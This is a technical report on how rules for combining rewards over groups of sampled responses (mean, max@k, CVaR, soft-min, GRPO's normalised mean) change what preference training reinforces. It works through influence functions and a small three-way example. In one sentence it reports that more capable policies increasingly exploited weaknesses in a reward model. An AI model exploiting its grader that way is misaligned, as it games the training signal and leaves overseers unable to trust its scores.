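# How the rule for combining rewards over sampled responses shapes what preference training rewards

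## How training on groups of sampled responses works

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, then learns which answers people want. Much of this later stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. In one widely used version, the model answers the same question several times and training compares the answers with each other. This comparison needs a rule for combining the scores, usually the average. Developers could also use the best score, the worst or the median, and these rules can reinforce quite different behaviour from the same scores.

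### Policies, prompts and rewards

Given a prompt $x$ (the input text), a model generates a response $y$ one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token and draws one, so a second run on the same prompt usually gives a different response. The probability of the whole response, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. The model, viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, is called a *policy*. Training moves probability from some responses to others.

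A reward $r(x,y)$ is a number assigned to one response. It can come from a learned model of human preferences, as is standard in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Vojnovic and Yun (2025) describe this process in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*. People compare pairs of responses, developers fit a reward model to those comparisons, and the reward model then scores the policy's responses. The reward can also come from an automatic check, such as a program that compares a final answer with the known one or runs unit tests on code. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) describes a shift in reasoning tasks from learned rewards to such checks.

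Checks work only for tasks with verifiable answers. For other tasks, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, describes using a language model to grade responses against written rubrics. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on another large Chinese model, describes combining fixed rules, learned scorers and language-model graders, on the grounds that learned scorers are easier to exploit while language-model graders are noisier.

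None of these measures quality directly. The *reward error* is the difference between the reward a grader gives a response and the response's true quality. This error matters more as policies improve. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), from the chipmaker NVIDIA, reports that larger and more capable policies increasingly exploited weaknesses in the reward model, particularly when the reward model was smaller than the policy.

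A pass-or-fail check gives each response a reward of 1 or 0. The *success probability* $p$, the chance that one sampled response passes, is then enough to describe how well the policy does on a prompt.

### From rewards to an update

The simplest quantity to raise is the expected reward, in which every response the policy might give counts in proportion to its probability. Nobody can list all the responses to a prompt, so the gradient (the direction in which to nudge the parameters) has to come from samples. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, start from the formula that makes this possible, the policy gradient:

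$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

Training on sampled responses relies on the fact that the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. This identity turns a sum over every possible response into an average over sampled ones. The training algorithm samples a response, finds the parameter change that would make it more likely, and scales that change by the reward. A negative reward makes the response less likely.

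Used raw, the formula is noisy. If all rewards lie between 10 and 11, every sampled response gets a strong push upwards, and it takes a great many samples before the small differences between them show through. The remedy is to subtract a *baseline* $b$ and scale by $r - b$ instead. Any baseline that does not depend on the sampled response leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because probabilities sum to one:

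$$\mathbb{E}\big[\, b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big] = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The multiplier that a response ends up with is its *advantage*. A positive advantage raises the response's probability and a negative one lowers it.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind the standard form of RLHF, trains a second network, the critic, to predict the baseline. The critic is usually about as large as the policy. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) drops the critic and uses the average reward of several responses to the same prompt as the baseline. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* estimates that this roughly halves the memory and computation that training needs.

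### One training step

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO in February 2024 to train a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. Each training step handles every prompt in the batch as follows.

1. Sample $G$ responses $y_1, \dots, y_G$ from the current policy. These are the *group*.
2. Score each one, which gives rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$.
3. Compute an advantage for each response by subtracting the group mean and dividing by the group standard deviation:
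$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$
4. Move the parameters in the direction $\frac{1}{G}\sum_i A_i \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$, averaged over the prompts in the batch.

If one response in a group of four passes a check and the other three fail, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The passing response then has an advantage of about 1.73, and each failing response has one of about −0.58. The update raises the probability of the passing response and lowers the probability of the three failures, whose combined advantage is equal in size to that of the passing response.

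The algorithm also has two safeguards. Clipping removes the incentive to push a token's probability further once it has left a set range around its value at sampling time, such as 0.8 to 1.28 times that value in *GLM-5*. The *KL penalty*, with coefficient $\lambda$, discourages the policy from moving away from a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning.

In the original experiment, the rewards came from a learned model rather than a check. The DeepSeek team sampled 64 responses per question, set $\lambda$ to 0.04 and trained on about 144,000 questions. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH benchmark.

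A group whose responses all earn the same reward contributes nothing to step 4, since every advantage is zero. If each response passes a pass-or-fail check with probability $p$, all $G$ responses get the same result with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For a hard prompt with $p = 0.05$, this happens in about 66% of groups of eight and about 4% of groups of 64.

Developers deal with these silent groups in different ways. *ZGCM-1* (2026), on an open model for mathematics and web search, filters them out and samples replacements. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026), on a model for operations research, compares three interventions with the ordinary method over 200 updates. One replaces the group mean with a constant of 0.1 whenever no response earns a positive reward, so that training makes every failed response less likely. After the comparison, the team kept the ordinary group mean in its main recipe and relied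 on graded rewards for failures, so that a near miss and a hopeless attempt receive different rewards.

Ties may also help explain a result from the small-search-agent work. In all three random seeds, a reward for exactly matching the reference answer did worse than one that gave partial credit for overlapping words, even when performance was measured by exact match.

### How common the method is in 2026

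Technical reports from 2026 describe group-based training for a wide range of models. DeepSeek used GRPO to train the specialist models behind *DeepSeek-V4*, one for each domain. NVIDIA ran a version of it on *Nemotron 3 Ultra* with 16 responses per prompt, in a single stage that covered mathematics, software engineering, search, safety and ordinary chat. *GLM-5* reports groups of 32 for reasoning tasks. *RynnBrain* (2026) reports groups of five for a model trained in the kind of physically grounded reasoning robots need.

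Implementations of GRPO differ in their details. *RynnBrain* keeps a KL penalty with $\lambda = 0.02$, whereas the GLM-5 team removed the penalty from its reasoning stage to speed up improvement. For coding and search agents, the GLM-5 team subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. Other laboratories have published related methods under their own names, including GSPO and SAPO from Alibaba's Qwen team and DAPO from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) surveys all three.

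However, not every stage of training uses groups. DeepSeek replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage of its earlier pipeline with *distillation*, in which one model learns to match the token probabilities of its specialist teachers. NVIDIA and the GLM-5 team also use distillation after reinforcement learning, with one response per prompt, because the teachers supply the learning signal and there is no need to compare responses. The rule for combining rewards still matters in these pipelines, but some of its influence is indirect, through what the teachers learned from their own groups. All of this evidence comes from developers who publish their training methods, so we can infer little from it about closed models.

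### Four places where training combines numbers

Papers use the word "aggregation" for several different operations, and it is easy to read a result about one as a result about another.

In this report, *aggregation rule* means the function that combines the rewards for the responses to one prompt into the single quantity that training increases. The mean and the maximum are two examples.

Training also combines results across prompts, nearly always by averaging. Even with a plain average, the choice of tasks affects how much each one contributes. NVIDIA found that as it added more kinds of task, each kind supplied only a few samples per batch and its learning signal became diluted, so the company trained more than ten specialist teachers. The aggregation rule can also shift the balance between prompts by giving a stronger learning signal to prompts of a certain difficulty. The *prompt weight*,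 $w(p)$, is the factor by which the rule scales the signal from a prompt with success probability $p$. In GRPO, it comes from dividing by the standard deviation.

Whether rewards are combined within prompts or across them makes no difference for the mean, but it does for other rules. Suppose two responses to one prompt earn 0 and 1, and two responses to another earn 2 and 3. The mean is 1.5 whether one averages each prompt first or pools all four rewards. Taking the best response to each prompt and then averaging gives 2, while taking the best of all four gives 3, and the first prompt contributes nothing. An instruction to train on the best response therefore needs to specify which responses are being compared.

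Training also combines the judgements of the people or graders who rate a response, before that response has a reward. This step has large effects too. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, found that training on every rater's judgement reduced toxic output about 53% more than training on the majority vote.

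Finally, training averages over tokens. Each response has a single advantage, but the update has a term for each token, and programmers can average these terms in two ways. Suppose a group has two responses, one of 100 tokens and one of 900. Averaging over all 1,000 tokens gives the long response 90% of the weight. Averaging within each response first gives each response half the weight, so a token in the long response counts for a ninth as much as a token in the short one. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes two runs with the same data and rewards that differ only in how the code does this averaging. One run drifts towards concise answers and the other towards rambling ones.

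Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, tested both methods on two small models, along with their own compromise, which averages tokens separately over responses with positive advantages and responses with negative ones. For Qwen3-1.7B on one training set, accuracy at the end of training was 47.0% with the compromise, 44.8% when averaging within responses first and 43.6% when averaging over all tokens. On another model and training set, averaging over all tokens reached the highest peak accuracy. The differences are a few percentage points at most and don't consistently favor one method, but they are large enough to confound an experiment on aggregation rules. Such an experiment has to use the same token-averaging method throughout to isolate the effect of the rule.

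Unless stated otherwise, the discussion below assumes that each response has one fixed reward, that prompts are averaged with equal weight, and that the way tokens are averaged does not change.

### Three ways of answering one prompt

A small example will serve for comparing the rules. A user asks for help with a database that has stopped working, and the policy has three ways of answering. Careful gives safe advice that helps a little. Direct gives plain instructions that usually fix the problem but occasionally destroy data. Long shot attempts an ambitious repair that seldom works and otherwise changes nothing. Each way of answering has its own distribution of rewards:

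| Way of answering | Reward of a sampled response |
|---|---|
| Careful | 0.4 always |
| Direct | 1 with probability 0.9; −4 with probability 0.1 |
| Long shot | 3 with probability 0.1; 0 with probability 0.9 |

Direct and Long shot each have a *tail*, meaning rare responses with a very low or very high reward. Suppose for now that the grader makes no errors, so even rewards of −4 and 3 accurately measure how good the responses are. Training can move probability towards any of the three, so which one should it favour?

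## The rules, and how each turns rewards into updates

Training favours different ways of answering depending on how it summarises the distribution of rewards each one produces. An aggregation rule $T$ turns that distribution into one number. Let $R$ be the reward of one response sampled from the policy, and let $Q(u)$ be the $u$-quantile of $R$, meaning that a fraction $u$ of responses earn $Q(u)$ or less, so $Q(0.5)$ is the median.

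### Two families of rules

| Rule | Definition | Weight $W(u)$ on the reward at rank $u$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}[R]$ | 1 everywhere |
| Max@k | $\mathbb{E}[\max(R_1,\dots,R_k)]$ | $k\,u^{k-1}$ |
| Min@k | $\mathbb{E}[\min(R_1,\dots,R_k)]$ | $k\,(1-u)^{k-1}$ |
| Quantile rule at level $\tau$ | $Q(\tau)$ | all of it at $u=\tau$ |
| CVaR at level $\alpha$ | mean of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of rewards | $1/\alpha$ up to $u=\alpha$, then 0 |
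| Trimmed mean | mean after dropping a fraction $\gamma$ at each end | $1/(1-2\gamma)$ between $\gamma$ and $1-\gamma$, else 0 |
| Soft-max ($\beta>0$) and soft-min ($\beta<0$) | $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta R}]$ | none: the weight depends on the size of the reward |

Every rule except the last is a weighted average of sorted rewards, which statisticians call an L-statistic:

$$T = \int_0^1 Q(u)\,W(u)\,du$$

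*OrderGrad* (Parmas, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trains on this family directly. It sorts the rewards of $k$ sampled responses at a time and gives each rank its own weight. The $j$-th lowest of $k$ rewards corresponds roughly to the quantile at $j/(k+1)$ of the full distribution, and the match is looser when $k$ is small. For instance, Direct's median reward is 1, but the expected middle reward of three Direct responses is 0.86, because at least two of the three destroy data 2.8% of the time.

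The same family appears in finance. *Distortion Risk Measures and Elicitability* (2014) calls two of its members, Value-at-Risk (a quantile) and Expected Shortfall (CVaR), the most popular risk measures. Other names for CVaR include Average Value at Risk and TailVaR, according to *Comparative and qualitative robustness for law-invariant risk measures* (2012).

The soft-max and soft-min rules work differently. They transform each reward, average the results, and then undo the transformation:

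$$T = \varphi^{-1}\big(\mathbb{E}[\varphi(R)]\big), \qquad \varphi(r)=e^{\beta r}$$

*TAP* (Dong, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses the soft-min rule and interprets its value as a *certainty equivalent*, the guaranteed reward that a risk-averse user would value as much as the gamble. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the formula approaches the highest possible reward as $\beta$ grows, the lowest as $\beta$ becomes very negative, and the mean as $\beta$ approaches zero. The mean belongs to both families because it weights all ranks equally and leaves rewards untransformed.

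The first family weights a reward by its rank, and the second by its size. Doubling every reward doubles the score under any rule in the first family and does not change the order of the policies. Under the soft-max rule, doubling the rewards also doubles the effective tilt. At $\beta=0.5$, Direct scores 0.81 and Long shot 0.60, but if developers double all the rewards without changing $\beta$, Long shot overtakes Direct. A value of $\beta$ is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards.

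### The three ways of answering, compared

Each row below scores a policy that always answers in one way.

| Rule | Careful | Direct | Long shot | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30 | Direct |
| Median | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.00 | Direct |
| Trimmed mean, 10% off each end | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.00 | Direct |
| Max@4 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.03 | Long shot |
| Soft-max, $\beta=1$ | 0.40 | 0.90 | 1.07 | Long shot |
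| Min@2 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.03 | Careful |
| CVaR, worst 20% | 0.40 | −1.50 | 0.00 | Careful |
| Soft-min, $\beta=-1$ | 0.40 | −1.76 | 0.10 | Careful |

The median and the trimmed mean give Direct the same score it would get if it never destroyed any data. CVaR gives the disasters more weight because it averages only the worst 20% of responses. For Direct, half of those are disasters at −4 and half are ordinary successes at 1, so its score is −1.5.

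The parameters matter as much as the choice of rule. Long shot's expected best reward among $k$ samples is $3(1-0.9^k)$, which is 0.81 for three samples and 1.03 for four, while Direct's stays just below 1. Max@3 therefore favours Direct, and max@4 favours Long shot. Direct leads Careful under the mean, but a soft-min tilt of only about −0.08 makes them equal, and Careful has the higher CVaR for any $\alpha$ below about 0.83. The soft-max rule needs a tilt of about 0.8 before Long shot overtakes Direct.

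A policy can also mix its ways of answering. In seven of the eight rows, no mixture beats the winner. Under max@4, however, a policy that answers with Long shot 61% of the time and Direct otherwise scores 1.33, well above either alone. The mixture does better because, over four attempts, Direct almost guarantees a 1 and Long shot adds a chance of a 3.

### The advantage is an influence function

The table says which policy a rule would like best, but training never compares finished policies. It only nudges probabilities, so each response needs an advantage. Robust statistics, the study of how much a few odd data points can distort an estimate, already has the right tool for this. The *influence function* of a rule measures what happens to $T$ when a small share $\varepsilon$ of the responses is replaced by responses with reward $r$:

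$$\mathrm{IF}_T(r) = \lim_{\varepsilon\to 0}\frac{T\big((1-\varepsilon)F+\varepsilon\,\delta_r\big)-T(F)}{\varepsilon}$$

Here $F$ is the current distribution of rewards and $\delta_r$ is a distribution that always gives $r$. A small change in the parameters shifts a little probability between responses. To first order, the effect on $T$ is the sum of those shifts, each multiplied by the influence of the response's reward. The step from the gradient of a probability to the gradient of its logarithm then works exactly as it did for the expected reward:

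$$\nabla_\theta T = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathrm{IF}_T(r(x,y))\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big]$$

So the influence function is the advantage. Chu, Blanchet and Glynn (2019) proved this chain rule in *Probability Functional Descent* for a broad class of functions of a probability distribution. They list the ordinary advantage in reinforcement learning as the special case for expected reward. They also note that adding a constant to an influence function changes nothing, which is also why a fixed baseline is allowed.

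**Mean.** Replacing a share $\varepsilon$ of responses with a response of reward $r$ changes the mean from $\mu$ to $(1-\varepsilon)\mu+\varepsilon r$. The influence of that response is $r-\mu$.

**Soft-max and soft-min.** Write $M=\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta R}]$. The replacement changes $M$ at the rate $e^{\beta r}-M$, and differentiating $\frac{1}{\beta}\log M$ gives

$$\mathrm{IF}(r)=\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\frac{e^{\beta r}}{M}-1\right)$$

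Jiang and colleagues derive this advantage with positive $\beta$, and Dong and colleagues derive it with negative $\beta$. When $\beta$ is positive, the advantage rises exponentially with the reward but never falls below $-1/\beta$, so a terrible response gets almost the same advantage as a mediocre one. When $\beta$ is negative, the advantage falls exponentially as the reward drops but never rises above $1/|\beta|$, so an excellent response gets almost the same advantage as a mediocre one.

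**Quantile.** Let $q=Q(\tau)$, and let $f(q)$ be the density of rewards there. Adding responses at or below $q$ pushes the quantile down, and adding responses above it pushes the quantile up. How far it moves depends on how thinly the rewards are spread near $q$:

$$\mathrm{IF}(r)=\begin{cases}-(1-\tau)/f(q) & \text{if } r\le q\\ \tau/f(q) & \text{if } r>q\end{cases}$$

This is a step. A response just above the median gets the same advantage as a spectacular one.

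**CVaR.** CVaR averages all the quantiles from 0 to $\alpha$, so its influence function is the average of theirs. *Range Value-at-Risk* (2020) takes this route for averages over any range of quantiles. With $q$ now standing for $Q(\alpha)$, the result is

$$\mathrm{IF}(r)=q-\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha-\frac{\max(q-r,\,0)}{\alpha}$$

Every response above $q$ gets the same positive advantage. Below $q$, the advantage falls $1/\alpha$ times as fast as the reward, or five times as fast when the rule targets the worst 20% ($\alpha = 0.2$).

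For every rule in the sorted-reward family, the slope of the influence function at reward $r$ is $W(F(r))$, the weight the rule gives to the rank of $r$. This slope is 1 everywhere for the mean and $k\,F(r)^{k-1}$ for max@k. The max@k slope agrees with the derivative that Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026) obtain for best-of-$N$ sampling in *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO*.

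To see the shapes side by side, take a policy that chooses each of the three ways of answering a third of the time. Its responses then earn one of five rewards, with these advantages:

| Rule | −4 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −4.40 | −0.40 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 2.60 |
| Max@4 | −0.52 | −0.52 | −0.46 | 0.25 | 7.48 |
| Soft-max, $\beta=1$ | −0.99 | −0.56 | −0.35 | 0.19 | 7.80 |
| Min@2 | −7.97 | −0.24 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
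| Soft-min, $\beta=-1$ | −21.24 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| CVaR, worst 20% | −19.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Median | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under max@4, a response that destroys the user's data is penalized no more than one that does nothing. The median row is all zeros because a third of the responses earn exactly 0.4 and the median falls well inside that group, so a small shift in probability does not change it. The step formula requires smoothly spread rewards, which pass-or-fail checks don't produce either.

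The shape also shows which grading mistakes can do damage. If a grader wrongly gives one response an enormous reward, its advantage is enormous under the mean, max@k and the soft-max rule. CVaR and the soft-min rule cap that advantage but have no cap on the downside. A quantile with smoothly spread rewards caps both. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) draws the same line for the scores themselves. However small the share of contaminated outcomes, an extreme enough value can move the mean by any amount, and the same holds for CVaR in its bad tail, whereas quantiles are much less sensitive. (Statisticians also use a cruder measure, the breakdown point, which is the share of bad data a rule can tolerate before it fails completely.)

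### From the formula to a group

A training run has only a group of samples, so it has to estimate these quantities. Tang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, score a whole group of $k$ responses with some function $f$ and give each response the advantage

$$A_i = f(\text{all } k \text{ responses}) - f(\text{the other } k-1)$$

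The leave-one-out advantage is a finite version of the influence function, since it measures how much the group's score changes when one response is removed. When the combining rule $f$ is the maximum, only the best response gets a non-zero advantage, equal to its lead over the second best. In a group with rewards 0, 0, 1 and 3, the response with reward 3 gets an advantage of 2 and the others get 0.

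Parmas and colleagues let the group be larger than $k$. For each response, they average the rule's value over all subsets of size $k$ that contain it, then subtract the average over all subsets that leave it out. With max@2 and the same four rewards, the advantages are −1, −1, −0.33 and 2.33, so the losing responses now provide some training signal too. The extra computation takes about a millisecond for a batch of 10,000 rewards.

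### A rule as objective and a rule as baseline

"We replaced the mean with the median" can describe two different changes. One makes the median the objective, so the advantage is the step function above. The other keeps the ordinary reward but subtracts the group's median from it instead of the group's mean. This changes only the baseline, so the policy still learns to raise its mean reward.

At least, it does if the baseline for each response leaves that response out, as Parmas and colleagues require. Many implementations break this condition by computing one statistic $b$ from the whole group and subtracting it from every reward. The consequence follows from the policy gradient formula. Multiplying $b$ by the sum of the group's log-probability gradients gives, on average, the gradient of $\mathbb{E}[b]$. So the update really raises

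$$\mathbb{E}[R]-\tfrac{1}{G}\,\mathbb{E}[b]$$

If $b$ is the group mean, this equals $(1-1/G)\,\mathbb{E}[R]$, so the only effect is a slightly smaller step. If $b$ is the group maximum, training raises the mean minus a fraction of max@G. With groups of four, Careful then scores 0.30, Direct 0.25 and Long shot 0.04. Careless use of the maximum as a baseline therefore pushes training away from Long shot, even though using the maximum as the objective favours it.

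A step meant to reduce noise can also change the objective when the objective is not the mean. Tang and colleagues tried subtracting the average advantage within each group to reduce noise. They proved that for max@k this changes the objective to $\frac{k-1}{k}$ times the best reward plus $\frac{1}{k}$ times the second best. With four samples, the second-best reward gets a quarter of the weight, which is a mild change, but the method no longer optimizes max@k.

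### When the choice of rule matters

Sometimes the same policy is optimal under every rule. Suppose every response has a fixed reward and the policy can put its probability anywhere. A policy that always gives the best response earns the highest reward $r^*$ with certainty, and every rule here gives it a score of $r^*$. No policy can earn more than $r^*$, and all these rules are monotone, meaning that raising rewards never lowers the score, so no policy can score higher. Putting all the probability on the best response is therefore optimal under the mean, the median, CVaR and the other rules here. The rules can disagree about whether this policy is optimal only if one of these assumptions fails.

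Randomness is the most obvious candidate. Whether Direct destroys data may depend on facts about the user's database that the prompt doesn't reveal, so the policy can choose to answer directly but can't control the outcome. Dong and colleagues built their method for this situation. In their simplest test, a policy picks between a safe option and a risky one that usually gives a higher reward but ends in catastrophe 10% of the time. The policy trained with GRPO learned to take the risk, while the one trained with the soft-min method learned to avoid it. When the risky option never gave the higher reward, both policies learned to choose the safe one. They also show that the mean reward exceeds the certainty equivalent unless the reward is certain.

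With a KL penalty, the rules can lead to different best policies even when rewards are fixed, because the penalty discourages putting all the probability on one response. Take two responses with rewards 0 and 1, a reference model that gives each a probability of one half, and $\lambda=1$. The best policy under the mean gives the good response 73% of the time. Under max@2 it does so 66% of the time, since one good response in two tries is enough, and under min@2, 84%.

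Shared parameters have a similar effect across prompts. *CurveRL* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines a prompt's weight as the effect of a small rise in its success probability on the training objective, and compares this definition to influence functions. With a pass-or-fail check, each rule becomes a function $g(p)$ of the success probability: $p$ for the mean, $1-(1-p)^k$ for max@k, and $p^k$ for min@k. The paper shows that the prompt weight $w(p)$ is then the derivative $g'(p)$. For max@4 the weight is 2.92 at $p=0.1$ and 0.004 at $p=0.9$, so nearly all the learning signal comes from hard prompts. For min@4 the two weights are swapped. The weights would affect only the order of learning if the model could master every prompt at once, but they also affect where training ends up when progress on one prompt hinders progress on another.

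Finally, real training takes a finite number of steps from a particular starting point. Jiang and colleagues set up a choice among 100 options with fixed rewards and started the policy on a cluster around an option worth 0.6, far from the best option, worth 1.0. The optimum is the same for every $\beta$, but training on the mean stayed at 0.6, while training with $\beta$ of 4 or more reached 1.0.

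They trace this to a flaw in the mean's update, which can make the best option *less* likely. Suppose the policy gives 1% to an option worth 1, 80% to one worth 0.6 and 19% to one worth 0. The middle option is better than average and very common, so its score inside the model grows quickly, which lowers the probability of the rare best option. After one update with a step size of 1, the best option falls from 1% to 0.95%. With $\beta=8$ it rises to 1.04%. Beyond some point, though, larger values of $\beta$ slow the improvement down again.

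Tang and colleagues ran a similar test with 100 fixed rewards drawn from a normal distribution. Training on the mean improved the mean reward fastest per step, and training on max@4 improved max@4 fastest. But max@4 training gained more mean reward than mean training did for a given distance from the starting policy, because its updates were more conservative.

CVaR can get stuck for a different reason. Careful and Long shot have equal advantages under CVaR in the table above, because neither ever earns less than 0. Exact gradient updates would remove Direct and leave the other two with half the responses each. 45% of responses would then earn 0, including all of the worst 20%, so a small shift towards Careful would not change CVaR. Training would stop at a CVaR of 0, although always using Careful would give 0.4. The policy that scores best when finished policies are compared can therefore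 be one that training under the same rule never reaches.

### Non-linear GRPO

Since every rule has an influence function, one algorithm can in principle train on any of them. Takakura and colleagues call their algorithm *non-linear GRPO* because most rules, unlike the mean, are not linear in the policy's probabilities. For each prompt, it works as follows.

1. Sample a group of responses and score them.
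2. Treat the group as if it were the policy's whole distribution, and compute the influence of each response on the rule.
3. Use these influences in place of the rewards, and run the rest of GRPO unchanged, including clipping and the KL penalty.
4. Sample again and recompute the influences, since they depend on the current policy.

The algorithm includes earlier methods for CVaR and the soft-max rule as special cases, and it can also combine several rewards. In one test, the team trained a 7-billion-parameter model with two conflicting rewards, one for responses of length 50 and one for length 150, and scored each reward by the best of several samples. The trained model produced a mix of short and long responses. Ordinary GRPO on the average of the two rewards produced medium-length responses that matched neither target.

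If the rule is concave (the score of a mixture of two policies is at least the average of their scores) and sufficiently smooth, and there is a KL penalty, the method's gap to the best possible policy provably shrinks exponentially with the number of updates. Max@k meets the conditions on the rule. The algorithm still runs with min@k, which does not meet them, but without the guarantee. The proof covers exact updates to a probability distribution, with an extra error term for inexact ones, but training a neural network's parameters is more complicated.

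Estimating the influences from a small group adds error. Takakura and colleagues prove that the squared error for best-of-$N$ rules is at most a constant divided by the group size, but the constant grows steeply with $N$. For the best of four and their group size of eight, the bound is 18 times the squared reward range, although the error can never exceed 4 times the squared range. The evidence that groups of eight are large enough therefore comes from their experiments rather than the theorem.

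In step 3, the practical version of the algorithm subtracts the group mean from the influences and divides by their standard deviation, as GRPO does with rewards. With a single pass-or-fail reward, a group contains only two distinct influences, one for passing and one for failing. Standardising them gives the same result whatever their values, as long as passing has the higher one. Max@k, the soft-min rule and the mean therefore all produce the same advantages as ordinary GRPO. To train on a different rule with such a reward, developers have to leave out the division.

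## What the group mean and GRPO's normalised mean reward

Under the mean, a response twice as far below the average is pushed down twice as hard, however rare it is, so the size of a disaster matters. If Direct's disasters earned −10 instead of −4, its mean would fall from 0.5 to −0.1 and training would favour Careful. The switch from Direct to Careful happens at a disaster reward of −5.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This makes rewards comparable across prompts with different reward scales, but it also changes what training rewards, in ways that depend on the group size and the kind of reward.

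### Reward differences lose their size

Vojnovic and Yun work out what GRPO raises when groups are very large. The standard deviation of each group then settles at $\sigma$, the standard deviation of rewards under the current policy, and the quantity that training raises for one prompt is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{old}}}[r]}{\sigma(\pi_{\text{old}})}$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that produced the samples. Every response to the prompt shares the same $\sigma$. With one prompt and no KL penalty, the update therefore points in the same direction as it would under the mean, and only its length changes. The length starts to matter when something competes with the reward, as the KL penalty does.

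In standard RLHF, the policy that best balances mean reward against the penalty multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by an exponential of its reward: $\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r/\lambda}$. Vojnovic and Yun look for the policies at which GRPO stops moving, leaving clipping aside. For large groups, every response that such a policy still uses satisfies

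$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{1-A(y)/\lambda},\qquad A(y)=\frac{r(x,y)-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of rewards under $\pi$ itself.

The exponential disappears because of how GRPO estimates its penalty. The estimate is correct on average, but its gradient at the current policy is that of the reverse KL divergence, which swaps the roles of the policy and the reference model. Vojnovic and Yun say it is unclear whether GRPO's designers intended this. The reward enters only through $A$, which stays the same if every reward shifts by a constant or, because of the division by $\sigma$, if every reward doubles.

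Suppose the reference model gives two responses equal probability, and $\lambda=0.04$. If one response's reward is higher by 0.01, standard RLHF gives it a probability of 56%. If its reward is higher by 1, standard RLHF gives it a probability of almost 100%. GRPO with large groups gives it 99.96% in both cases. Even if the reference model gives the better response a tiny probability, GRPO's stopping point gives it at least $1/(1+\lambda^2)$, or 99.84%.

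The division effectively shrinks the penalty's coefficient from $\lambda$ to $\lambda\sigma$, so the penalty weakens as the policy concentrates on one response. For pass-or-fail rewards, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) shows that normalisation rescales a KL penalty along with the reward if the code subtracts the penalty from the reward first, but not if it adds the penalty afterwards. If developers drop the division and correct the penalty's gradient, they recover the exponential form of standard RLHF.

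### One bad response in eight

Real groups are small, and their standard deviation varies with the rewards in them. In 38% of groups of eight responses from Direct, seven responses fix the problem and one destroys data. The rewards are then seven 1s and one −4, with a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of 1.65. The bad response gets an advantage of −2.65 and each good one gets 0.38.

Now suppose the disaster earns −4,000. Its advantage would be about −3,501 without the division, but is still −2.65 with it. The advantage would also be −2.65 if the eighth response earned 0.99, slightly less than the others.

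This number is $-\sqrt{7}$, and no advantage in a group of $G$ can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$ in size. To see why, let $d$ be the distance of one reward from the group mean. Deviations from a mean sum to zero, so the other $G-1$ deviations sum to $-d$. Their squares have the smallest possible total when they are all equal, and that total is $d^2/(G-1)$. The variance of the group is then at least

$$\frac{1}{G}\left(d^2+\frac{d^2}{G-1}\right)=\frac{d^2}{G-1}$$

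so the standard deviation is at least $|d|/\sqrt{G-1}$, and dividing $d$ by it gives at most $\sqrt{G-1}$. A lone outlier reaches this limit when all the other rewards tie. The limit is 3.9 for groups of 16 and 7.9 for groups of 64.

The limit protects training from a grader that mistakenly gives one response an enormous reward. It also hides how bad a real disaster is, and the outlier shrinks the differences between the other responses' advantages. Suppose four responses get a reward of 1, three get 0 and one gets −4. The advantage of a 1 is then 0.63 higher than that of a 0. If the last response gets −4,000 instead, the gap shrinks to 0.0008, and the update barely distinguishes fixing the problem from doing nothing.

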